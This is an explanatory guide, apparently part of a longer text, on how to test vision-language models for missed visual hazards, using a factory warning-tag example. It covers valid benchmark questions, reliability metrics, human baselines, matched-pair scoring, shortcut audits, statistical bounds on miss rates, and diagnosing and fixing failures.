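A search for blind spots may turn up a photograph in which a model overlooked a warning tag. That single failure may be due to chance, a vague question or a tag that most people would also overlook. To find out whether the model has a blind spot, an evaluator needs test cases with a clear right answer, a measure of how well people do, matching cases without the hazard, and enough trials to support a conclusion.

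### What makes a test question valid

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to write such cases. It contains 2,876 picture questions that ordinary adults can answer and current models often get wrong. Every question had to pass five checks, which the researchers call gates. The last column applies each gate to a photograph of a machine with a "do not start" tag.

| Gate | Requirement | Example |
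|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The wording leaves no doubt about what to look for | "Does anything on this machine forbid starting it?" instead of "Is this machine all right?" |
| Unique answer | Only one answer is right | The tag reads "do not start", not "ask Sam first" |
| Visual grounding | The picture alone supports the answer | Nobody needs to know the factory's colour code for tags |
| Human solvability | Three people independently answer correctly | Three people find and read the tag |
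| No text shortcut | Nobody can work out the answer without the picture | Half of the photographs show no such tag |

One group of annotators wrote the questions. To check that people could solve them, three other adults, who had not seen any model's answers, each answered alone. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in, but they could not crop or enhance the picture. A question passed if all three gave the verified answer and none found it ambiguous. When the three disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause. They rewrote unclear questions once and discarded those that failed again. If one person had made a careless mistake, the researchers could keep the question after another independent review.

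With only three annotators, a question that just 70% of adults can answer still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of getting three right answers, so some of the questions are probably harder for people than they appear. The annotators also saw the original pictures, while some of the models received resized copies, so resizing may have caused some of those models' errors. An evaluator who adopts the five gates should show people the same resized file the model receives.

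The best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, and the weakest solved 24.0%. Counting was the hardest ability, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the 131 counting questions. Some of the other errors would be dangerous if a model made them when reading a label or a gauge. For example, when a speech bubble contained the misspelt word "cirto", four of the models read it as "grito", the Spanish word for "shout", on every try.

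These scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday visual tasks, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered well. They do not report how many they removed or which models they used to choose them. If they removed 7,124 questions from a valid set of 10,000, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all of those, its 65.6% on the remaining 2,876 would correspond to about 90% on the full set. If they removed only 100, and it could answer all of them, the figure would be about 67%. The benchmark therefore shows that gaps exist and which abilities they affect, but not how common they are. An evaluator's own collection of past failures has the same limit.

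### Success on one try or on every try

Su and colleagues ran every question three times and counted it as solved if at least one answer was right, a metric called pass@3. One question required counting the rings of a certain colour. There were 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. If any of these guesses had happened to be right, the model would have received full credit.

A pass@3 score is compatible with a wide range of accuracy on a single try. Suppose the model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and its tries are independent. It fails all three with probability (1 − p)³, so

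1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656

(1 − p)³ = 0.344

p ≈ 0.30.

If the model instead always gets the same 65.6% of questions right and the others wrong, its accuracy on a single try is 65.6%. Real models fall somewhere in between, because they answer some questions reliably and others only sometimes.

The 30% is the lowest long-run accuracy that fits the score if the tries are independent. The share of recorded answers that were right could be as low as 21.9% (65.6%/3), if every solved question got exactly one right answer in three tries.

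Two models with the same published score could differ even more in reliability. A model with a 30% chance on every question would get all three tries right on about 3% of questions (0.3³), whereas the perfectly consistent model would do so on 65.6%.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, makes sense when a person can choose the best of several drafts. With a hazard, somebody usually acts on the only answer the system gives, so the evaluator should use pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. Even a system that reports the tag on a machine 99% of the time has only an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of reporting it on all 20 checks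 in a shift.

To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs the same case N times and counts the successes, c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the formula

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. For example, if the system reports the tag in 9 of 10 runs, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, which gives 70%. The simpler formula (c/N)^k in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives 73% here, and on average it is too high.

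The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each case before averaging. If a system always succeeds on one case and always fails on another, its average pass^3 is 50%. Cubing its overall success rate of 50% would give 12.5%.

### Whether people would notice the hazard

The annotators for HumanSightBench knew what to look for because the question directed them to it. The claim that any person would notice a hazard is stronger, since people at work are usually busy with something else. Drew and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 24 radiologists, who searched chest scans for lung nodules. In the last case, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of a nodule. According to *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, 20 of the radiologists (83%) missed it, most of them even though their eyes had landed on it.

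Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung, so this result does not mean that they miss 83% of unexpected diseases. But people also overlook hazards that are relevant to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten percent did not report a child running toward the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it.

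Expertise does not reliably help people notice unexpected things. In Drew and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did slightly better than untrained participants, none of whom noticed the gorilla. But expertise can make people more likely to miss such things, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. This may be because experts learn to ignore whatever does not help with their usual task.

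Before calling a system's failure a blind spot, the evaluator has to measure how often people notice the hazard under the conditions of the deployed task.

To test whether people notice the tag, the evaluator could ask technicians to collect serial numbers from photographs and note anything else the next shift should know. The instructions should not mention tags. The technicians should work at their normal pace and for as long as they usually do, because people who see five photographs in a quiet room will notice more than people who see three hundred.

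Tags should also be as rare as they are in the factory. Radiologists tend to miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, according to *Visual Illusions in Radiology*. If half of the photographs contain a tag, the technicians will soon start looking for tags. Keeping tags rare means the baseline needs many participants, because each person can see only one or two tags before becoming alert. A large set of photographs can't make up for having too few participants.

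A second baseline, in which people know to check the same photographs for hazards, is also useful. Suppose 98% of technicians find the tag when asked to look for it, but only 70% mention it while collecting serial numbers. A system that reports it 75% of the time is slightly better than a busy technician, but it misses many tags that are clearly visible in its input. That may still be useful if the system only assists a technician who will inspect the machine anyway, but if nobody else will look before the machine starts, the evaluator should judge the system against the 98%.

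Anyone who relies on a human baseline needs to know how the evaluator obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, lists what to report about a baseline, and the list also suits perception tests. It includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, their working conditions, and any differences between their test and the model's.

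### Scoring matched pairs

A system can do well on a test that contains only hazards by raising the alarm every time. Matched pairs prevent this because the system gets credit for a pair only if it reports the hazard in the hazardous version and raises no alarm in the safe one.

| System | Hazards found | False alarms | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "hazard" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
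| Never answers "hazard" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Finds most hazards and seldom raises false alarms | 90% | 10% | 80–90% |

The last row has a range because the pair score depends on whether the misses and false alarms occur in the same pairs. The share of pairs containing an error is 10% if they all do and 20% if none do.

The pair score cannot replace the other two columns. A system that always raises the alarm and one that never does both score zero, but the first would stop the factory and the second would let somebody start a tagged machine.

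In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) gave two small open models 150 pairs of pictures with an ordinary request, such as which camera settings to use for photographing trains. One picture in each pair showed a safe scene and the other a dangerous one, for example because the user was standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55% of the dangerous scenes but also in 45% of the safe ones, so the first figure alone would overstate how well it detected danger. It got both scenes right in only 16% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each picture, because it tended to give the same kind of answer to both. LFM2.5-VL-3B mentioned a risk in about a quarter of the scenes of each kind and got 9% of pairs right.

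When the probabilities behind a model's answers are available, the evaluator can also check whether the model gives the dangerous scene a higher risk score than the safe one. In a separate test on 600 pairs, Barrios and Barrios asked models to label each scene safe or unsafe. Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous scene the higher score in 88% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. Guessing gives 50% on the first measure and at most 25% on the second, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But part of the gap came from a poorly placed cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe". The best single cut-off would have raised the share of correct labels from 69.8% to 79.0%.

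To make a test pair for the warning tag, the evaluator can photograph the machine twice from a fixed camera, first with the warning tag and then with a tag marked "inspected" in its place. Swapping the tag is better than removing it, because if the second photograph had no tag, the system could pass by treating every tag as a warning without reading it.

### Tests that a system can pass from one clue

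A pair can differ in ways the evaluator did not intend. Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks that test whether models can judge if a situation is safe. In the chat part of one, MSSBench, they applied a rule that labels a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels. The rule was right 82.3% of the time without using anything in the scene. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 88.4%. Size predicted the label because the safe pictures came from an existing photo collection and the unsafe ones came from the web.

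The models probably did not exploit this clue. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the pictures to the same size, the two best open models ranked the scenes almost as well as before. On 88 pairs whose pictures matched in size, the rule's score fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. The flaw still matters because nobody could tell from the original score alone whether a model had understood the scenes.

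The wording of a request can also reveal the answer. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) paired the same photographs with harmless and harmful requests. It then replaced every photograph with a plain grey image and trained a linear probe on a small model's internal activations. The probe still scored a harmful request above a harmless one 96% of the time. In all five public benchmarks that the paper audited, the pictures alone predicted the labels to some degree.

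Their solution is to vary the picture and the request together. The table uses the paper's example of a dish that may have spoiled.

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

A rule that uses only the picture cannot distinguish the two requests about spoiled food, and one that uses only the request cannot distinguish serving fresh food from serving spoiled food, so either rule can pick out the unsafe combination in at most half of such groups. Linear probes on the middle layers of two small open models picked it out in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, so the models' internal activations contained information about both the picture and the request. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers were safe.

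The same design works for the tag. The evaluator shows the model a machine with a "do not start" tag and the same machine with an "inspected" tag, and asks it either to describe the machine or to help start it. The model should refuse only when asked to help start the machine with the "do not start" tag. It should still mention the warning when it describes that machine, so the evaluator needs to score that separately.

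Before trusting any result, the evaluator can run three quick checks for clues:

- Run the test with the picture missing or replaced by a grey one. Any score clearly above guessing means that the text gives something away.
- Try to predict the right answers from the files alone, using their dimensions, size, compression and date. If a tester pasted in the tag with editing software, the edited file may compress differently, so the tester should edit and save both versions in the same way.
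- If the test involves training a probe or a filter, keep all copies of a picture on the same side of the split between training and testing. In one way of splitting MSSBench, Zhang and colleagues found that 58.5% of its items shared a picture across the split. A simple lookup by file length then got every held-out label right.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the system reports the hazard in all n trials. It may still have a miss rate p above zero, since the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ if the trials are independent. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

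(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same formula for side effects that have not appeared in a small medical trial.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a system misses nothing in n trials, and n is more than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper limit on its miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this approximation for surgeons who have never had a particular complication. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

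The formula also applies to people. If all 20 participants in a human baseline notice a hazard, up to 14% of similar people might still miss it.

An evaluator with a budget of 300 trials may want to cover 30 kinds of hazard with 10 trials each. If the system makes no mistakes, the average miss rate across the 30 kinds is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but the upper limit for each kind is 26%. A system that misses a quarter of handwritten tags would still have a 6% chance of passing all ten of those trials (0.75¹⁰). Reporting only the total would hide this. Lowering the limit to 1% for each kind would take 299 trials per kind, or 8,970 in all, so it makes sense to give the most dangerous hazards more trials.

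These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Running one photograph 300 times can show that the system reliably finds the tag in that photograph, but little about other photographs. Milletarì and Kundu measured the effect in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points on the success rate. The correct figure was 7.3 points, almost three times as large. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

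(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M.

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs, while adding tasks also reduces the uncertainty from differences between tasks. After a few runs of each photograph, the evaluator usually learns more from a new photograph than from another run of an old one.

What counts as a separate trial is not always obvious. In one test in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, none of 20 components produced a false detection, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component once per operating regime gave 54 trials, still with no false detections, and lowered the limit to 5.4%. The paper cautiously based its verdict on the 20 components, because results from the same component are likely to be related. For the tag, ten photographs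 of one machine taken within a minute should probably count as one trial, since the same glare or awkward angle could spoil them all.

Besides being independent, the trials have to match the conditions of use, a requirement that Srivastava (2026) attaches to the same arithmetic in *R-BED*. Three hundred photographs of clean tags in good light put no limit on the miss rate for greasy tags in a dark corner. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that success has to carry over to items outside the test. A system trained on the test photographs may pass every trial and still miss new tags.

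Very low miss rates are hard to establish by testing alone. Kaur calculates that 520 trials without a failure are 77% as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so that result hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. The evaluator should work out the acceptable miss rate before testing begins. If a factory hangs 2,000 warning tags a year, a 1% miss rate means about 20 missed tags. To keep that to one a year, the miss rate would have to be 0.05%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent trials without a miss. A factory that can run only 300 trials would need a second safeguard, such as a padlock on the switch.

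## Finding the stage that failed and choosing a remedy

Once an evaluator has shown that a system keeps missing a hazard people notice, the next step is to find out which stage failed. With the "do not start" tag, the failure can occur at any of the four stages described at the beginning, from the input channel to the choice of what to report. An agent that can act may also report the tag and start the machine anyway.

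To find out why the model missed the tag, the evaluator has to change the input or the question and see how that affects the answer. Asking the model isn't enough, because its explanation may omit the cause. In one example from *Beyond What They Say*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called a polygon purple, but when the researchers added a misleading hint, it answered "red" and gave its reasoning without mentioning the hint.

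### Five tests in order

Before starting, the evaluator saves the exact input and the software version, and repeats the failing run a few times in fresh conversations. The evaluator also runs each test of the model on the matched photograph, in which the tag says "inspected".

1. Run the same-input human test. If people can't find the tag in the image the model received, the input channel lost it, and the other tests can wait until somebody has repaired the channel.

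2. Ask the model directly whether a tag on the machine says "do not start". A "yes" proves little on its own, because some models say yes to almost anything. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, counted a model as recognising something only if it said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. A model that tosses a coin passes that check one time in 16, and a model that always says yes never passes. For the tag, the wrong wordings could be "inspected", "wet paint" and "ask Sam first".

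3. Ask the open question suggested earlier, whether there is anything a person should know before starting the machine. A model that passes the direct test but fails this one can read the tag when told what to look for, but doesn't pick it out unprompted.

4. State the hazard in words. Add "A tag on the switch says 'do not start'" to the original request and see whether the behaviour changes. If the system now stops, it can act on the warning, and the fault lies somewhere between the picture and the decision. If it carries on, a better camera won't help. The control is the same sentence with "inspected" in it, since any added remark might make a model more cautious.

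5. Probe the representation, if the vendor gives access to it. When a model has failed the direct question, a probe can help to show whether the encoder lost the tag or a later step failed to use it.

The second and fourth tests can produce large differences. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenAI's o3 identified 83.5% of problems when asked about them directly (for example, whether the object named in a request was in the scene), but only 31.5% when given the request without such a question. The 83.5% may overstate the model's ability, because every item contained a problem and so the right answer to each type of direct question was always the same. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 98.3% of responses to risky requests were safe when the text stated the danger, compared with 53.3% when the danger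 appeared only in the picture.

If the model's behaviour changes in the fourth test, it may still not have found the tag in the photograph. It may well be following the added sentence without using the picture at all, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a test in which ten models followed the text when it conflicted with the picture.

| Result | Stage that probably failed | Remedy to try first |
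|---|---|---|
| People can't find the hazard in the model's input | Input channel | Higher resolution, a better converter or a second sensor |
| People find it, the model fails the direct question, and a probe fails too | Encoding | Another encoder, or retraining that includes the encoder |
| The model fails the direct question, but a probe succeeds | Use of the representation | Retraining, or a different model |
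| The model passes the direct question but fails the open one | Picking out what matters | A named check for this kind of hazard |
| The model passes the open question but omits the hazard during its task | Choice of what to report | A broader instruction or a separate open-ended check |
| The agent identifies the hazard but acts only when somebody states it in words | Link between perception and action | A separate step that writes down hazards before the agent acts |
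| The agent carries on even when the hazard is stated in words | Knowledge or decision | A supplied rule, or a safeguard outside the model |

A system can have two faults at once. Even if a sharper photograph makes the tag legible, the model may still leave it out of the reply. The evaluator should therefore start again from the first test after each repair.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

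Suppose a model represents a picture with two numbers. The first records the kind of machine shown, and the second is 1 if there is a warning tag and 0 if there isn't. A probe that reads the second number detects the tag every time. But if the model computes its answer from the first number alone, the tag doesn't affect the answer. This can happen because the evaluator chose the probe's weights to find the tag, while the model's weights were trained for other purposes.

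Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found a real case of this kind. They replaced photographs with plain black images and asked nine open models the original questions. A linear probe on each model's best layer could tell black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, so all nine models represented the difference. Yet while Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for 1.1% of the black images, Molmo2-4B did so for 99.4%. Black images are easy to detect, so the probes don't show that these models also encode small details.

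Text-only models behave the same way. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its own training. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) checks for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the probe still did well, its score would be weak evidence about the representation. To test whether the model uses the information, the evaluator has to change that information and see whether the answer changes, as Zhou and colleagues did when they copied internal states between matched pictures of animals.

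### Telling blindness from silence

The design of Shin's radiology study separates hazards that a model can't report from those it can report but leaves out. The 64 written cases combine eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight emergencies. Besides the open and focused instructions described earlier (report all significant findings, or give a detailed work-up of the nodule), Shin gave four models a strict instruction to report only the nodule.

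For one case, let R_open be 1 if the model reports the emergency under the open instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and define R_task in the same way for a narrower instruction. Then

gap = R_open − R_task.

A model's overall gap is its average gap over the cases in which R_open is 1. Shin excludes the other cases because a model that omits an emergency even when asked for everything may be unable to detect it.

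The rib-counting experiment used the same comparison on 48 pictures, which Shin made by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right of 12 chest images. The table shows how often each model reported the emergency in the written cases and the star in the images.

| Model | Emergency, focused request | Emergency, open request | Star, counting ribs | Star, open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
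| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

No model reported an emergency under the strict instruction. The effect was weaker in 36 driving cases, where the hazards were more striking, such as a child entering the road. The models reported 58–97% of those hazards when asked only about the vehicle in front.

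Reply length seems to matter. When Shin asked for a general report and added one question about the nodule, reports of the emergency fell from 100% to almost zero, and the replies averaged 189 characters. With three questions, the replies averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the emergency in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models still never reported it, so longer replies aren't a dependable remedy.

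Shin tested a second check. GPT-4o mini wrote reports on the nodule in 24 cases and mentioned none of the emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each original case with its report and had to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It found all 24 emergencies. On 24 matched cases without an emergency, it raised three false alerts (12%) but did not invent an emergency in any of them. In one, it disputed the report's classification of the nodule, and in the other two it flagged missing statements that something was normal or stable.

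These results have several weaknesses. Shin worked alone, and 64 cases built from eight emergencies vary less than 64 real patients would. Allowing for the repeated templates, the plausible range for GPT-4o's 8% is 0% to 23%. The two language models that scored the replies received only the first 1,500 characters, so they could have missed an emergency mentioned at the end. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole replies, the two OpenAI models reported 19–20% of emergencies, about twice as many as before. Among the 12 chest images, two were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, although the OpenAI models still scored zero with these removed. GPT-5's failure under the focused instruction is based on only nine usable pairs of answers. Most of the models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The comparison within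 each case is much more reliable than the percentages.

A model that reports only the nodule under the strict instruction has done what it was told. But the focused instruction called for a work-up without forbidding anything else, and a radiologist who noticed a collapsed lung while measuring a nodule would be expected to mention it. Shin answers the objection that the models were just following instructions by arguing that instructions cause inattention in people too. Viewers of the famous basketball video missed the gorilla because they had been told to count passes, and in another test 11 of 12 eye doctors missed signs of iron toxicity after a question that pointed them towards melanoma.

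The comparison with people is limited because the viewers who missed the gorilla had not noticed it, whereas Shin's tests can't show whether a model internally detected the emergency during the narrow task. But the sceptic's point affects the choice of remedy more than the danger. If an instruction caused the silence, changing the instruction or adding a second check may fix it, but a better encoder probably won't. Instructions don't always silence a model, however. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 96% of the emergencies even when Shin forbade it to mention them and told it that any mention would count as a failure.

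### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

An agent that reports every hazard may still do nothing about them. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in simulated kitchens containing one of six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink that the agent was about to use. In one test, the model inspected the scene and had to name any hazard. In the other, the same model was carrying out a household task and had to deal with the hazard before continuing.

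Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, named 52.5% of the hazards from pictures alone and took the right action for 33.1%. When the researchers added a written description of the objects and their states, it named 92.5% and acted correctly on 60.1%. The description raised both scores, so perception was part of the problem. But the model still failed to deal with about 40% of the hazards when it had the relevant facts in writing, and better vision would not fix those failures. Qwen3-VL-32B named 57.2% with the description but acted correctly on only 19.7%. It chose the expected next step 80.7% of the time when no hazard was present, so a general inability to plan doesn't explain the difference between how many hazards it named and how many it dealt with.

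The scoring was strict, counting an action only if it was the one the researchers had specified and the model also labelled its purpose as removing the hazard. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 scenes because of the cost. They also supplied the correct earlier actions at every step, which makes the test easier than real use. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none, so anyone relying on the naming test would have faced frequent false alarms.

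A model can also respond correctly to a hazard without naming it. From pictures alone, Gemini 1.5-ER named 5.6% of the food-spoilage hazards but took the right action for 93.5%. Evaluators who want to predict an agent's actions therefore have to test those actions directly.

### Failing to see and failing to know

Suppose a photograph shows two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. A model could fail to warn about the danger because it can't identify the bottles, or because it identifies them but hasn't learned that the products are dangerous together. It may also have learned this but fail to use it when given a picture.

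Vo and colleagues developed a way to tell these failures apart, using 6,979 questions about pictures of subjects such as landmarks, celebrities and animals. They first removed every question that any of their four open models could answer without the picture. Then they tested recognition with the four yes-or-no questions described earlier. If a model recognised the subject but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the subject's name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

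- The models failed to recognise the subject in 6–26% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.
- They recognised it but answered correctly only once the question named it in 13–21%.
- They recognised it and still gave a wrong answer when the question named it in 37–64%.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict which type of failure would occur, and had GPT-5 supply the matching help, such as a repaired image, the name of the subject or a relevant fact. Accuracy rose by 31–39 percentage points compared with giving no help, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the help to the failure and how much came from GPT-5's knowledge.

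Missing knowledge was the most common failure here because the questions asked for obscure facts, such as where an insect is native. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied everyday hazards in *When Helpers Become Hazards* and found that models scored over 80% on text-only multiple-choice questions about safety rules. But when a harmless-sounding question came with a picture that showed a danger, such as a cyclist's gear without a helmet, 18 models gave a proper warning in only 31% of cases on average. Recognising the right answer in a list is easier than volunteering a warning, but a gap that wide suggests that lack of knowledge is seldom the main problem with common hazards.

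Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe replies and found that 37% ignored the dangerous object in the picture, while 63% discussed it without treating it as dangerous. For example, the model identified a gun in one picture and then gave tips for swapping its parts. The model might have been able to name some of the ignored objects if asked.

### What each remedy can fix and what it costs

| Remedy | What it can repair | Main cost | Effect on false alarms |
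|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor or channel | Loss in the input | Equipment and upkeep | More, if either source can raise the alarm |
| Better converter or higher resolution | Loss in the input | More tokens to process | More, if it adds marks that no reader would see |
| Retraining | Encoding and use | Data, computing and a full retest | Varies widely between models |
| Broader instruction | Reporting | Longer replies | Varies widely between models |
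| Open-ended second check | Reporting, and sometimes action | Another model run for each input | 12% in Shin's small test |
| Restricted operation | Any stage, by avoiding the situation | Lost service | None, but the system must recognise its limits |

A second sensor works best if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, independently. If either can stop the machine, together they miss only 1% of hazards, but false alarms rise to 9.75%. If the machine stops only when both detect a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.25% and misses rise to 19%. Two cameras in the same room are exposed to the same glare, so their combined miss rate will be well above 1%. An electronic lock that reports whether the switch is locked doesn't depend on a camera.

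Improving the channel is usually the simplest fix when the human test fails. In the test of Word documents described earlier, keeping colour and highlighting let models find far more of the marked rules, but it also roughly doubled the amount of text they had to process.

Retraining can greatly reduce a specific fault. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on edited animal pictures, and its accuracy on the cases they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Transplanting only the retrained middle layers into the original model raised its accuracy to 24.3%, which fits their finding that the right count was already in the middle layers but later layers failed to use it. Since the training pictures came from the same benchmark, the result is weaker evidence that retraining would help with other kinds of unusual picture.

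A mistaken diagnosis can make retraining harmful. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real photographs over its answers to black images, and the share of black images for which it invented an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They later found that the rule they had used to choose the training examples mislabelled many honest refusals as inventions. For this model, about two-thirds of the answers it labelled as inventions were really refusals. If the training examples had a similar mix, the training penalised the model for saying the image was black, which would explain much of the increase.

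The same remedy can help one model and harm another. Lou and colleagues tested several remedies on 400 cases, half of them unsafe. Each pair of figures below gives the share of unsafe cases that received a proper warning, then the share of safe cases that received a normal answer.

| Change | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 94% | 33% / 100% | 28.5% / 97.5% |
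| Written caption instead of the picture | 36.5% / 99% | 27.5% / 100% | 18.5% / 90.5% |
| Safety instruction | 24.5% / 67% | 41.5% / 100% | 46% / 97% |
| Retraining with VLGuard | 29.5% / 54.5% | 43.5% / 94.5% | 19% / 95.5% |
| Retraining with SPA-VL | 41% / 100% | 35% / 100% | 42.5% / 99% |

Training on VLGuard, a set of safety examples, made the Llama model refuse or mishandle nearly half of the harmless requests and warn about fewer dangers than before. With 200 cases of each kind, differences of a few points could be chance, but the effect on harmless requests is too large for that. Captions helped little, perhaps because a short caption leaves out the small details in which these dangers often lie. Even without a picture or caption, all three models earned credit on 22–25% of the unsafe cases, so some of their warnings must have been general advice.

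Another option is to require the system to ask the user a clarifying question. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, this raised the scores of o3 and GPT-4o above 94%, while telling them to be cautious raised their scores by about 15 points. But every one of those cases contained something to ask about. In a factory where most machines carry no warning tag, a compulsory question would interrupt every job, and technicians would soon click through it.

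An open-ended second check suits a model that can report a hazard but doesn't. Its false alarms matter more when hazards are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 scans contain an unexpected emergency and the check performs as it did in Shin's test, it will find all 10 and raise about 124 false alarms, or about 12 for each real emergency. That test had only 24 cases of each kind, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%, and the check could miss up to about 12% of emergencies. The check also can't recover anything that the channel removed, unless it works from a fuller copy of the input.

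Passing the warning to an agent helps less reliably. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for hazards and tell the agent what it found. With this help, Qwen3-VL-32B dealt with 71.1% of appliance hazards, up from 0.7%, but its success with fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. Its overall success rate across the six kinds of hazard rose from 19.7% to 32.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the decline on fire hazards.

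Restricting the system is the quickest remedy and works even when nobody knows which stage failed. Waymo did this when it stopped driverless freeway trips. The scheduling program could be barred from starting any machine until a technician on site has confirmed that the switch is clear. The company would then lose much of the benefit of automation, so it will face pressure to lift the restriction early.

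A system can also decline cases it is likely to get wrong, but it may have to decline many cases for a small gain in accuracy. When Hong and Quan let models answer only the half of the questions on which their scores looked most reliable, accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points. Pixtral-12B, the model that most often invented answers despite registering the black image, didn't improve.

### Retesting on fresh cases

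A system's success on photographs it used to fail is weak evidence that it has improved. Engineers may have tuned the fix to those photographs, and some of the old failures may have been chance. If a system randomly misses each tag 30% of the time, then on a second run it will report about 70% of the tags it missed on the first, even if nobody has changed anything.

The evaluator therefore needs to run both the old and new versions on cases the engineers have never had. The invented results below show how four sets of cases can reveal when an apparent fix is only a patch.

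| Test set | Old version raises the alarm | New version raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs that revealed the fault | 0% | 95% |
| New photographs of handwritten "do not start" tags | 20% | 85% |
| Other warnings, such as printed signs and taped-over switches | 25% | 30% |
| Tags that say "inspected" | 3% | 18% |

The fix works for handwritten tags on machines that the engineers never photographed, so the system hasn't just memorised their photos. But it hardly helps with other ways of giving the same warning, which people would treat alike. Waymo's recalls suggest a similar pattern, in which one form of freeway closure after another caused trouble. The new version also stops the machine for six times as many harmless tags as the old one did. If harmless tags greatly outnumber warnings in the factory, technicians may start to ignore the alarm.

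To judge whether a difference is more than chance, the evaluator can count the cases that only one of the two versions got right. If the fix made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either version. Suppose nine favour the new version and three favour the old. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. A split of at least 20 to 4 would occur less than 0.2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Shin used to compare instructions. Whatever the test shows, the three or four cases that got worse are worth examining, because one of them may involve a more serious hazard than any in the cases that improved.

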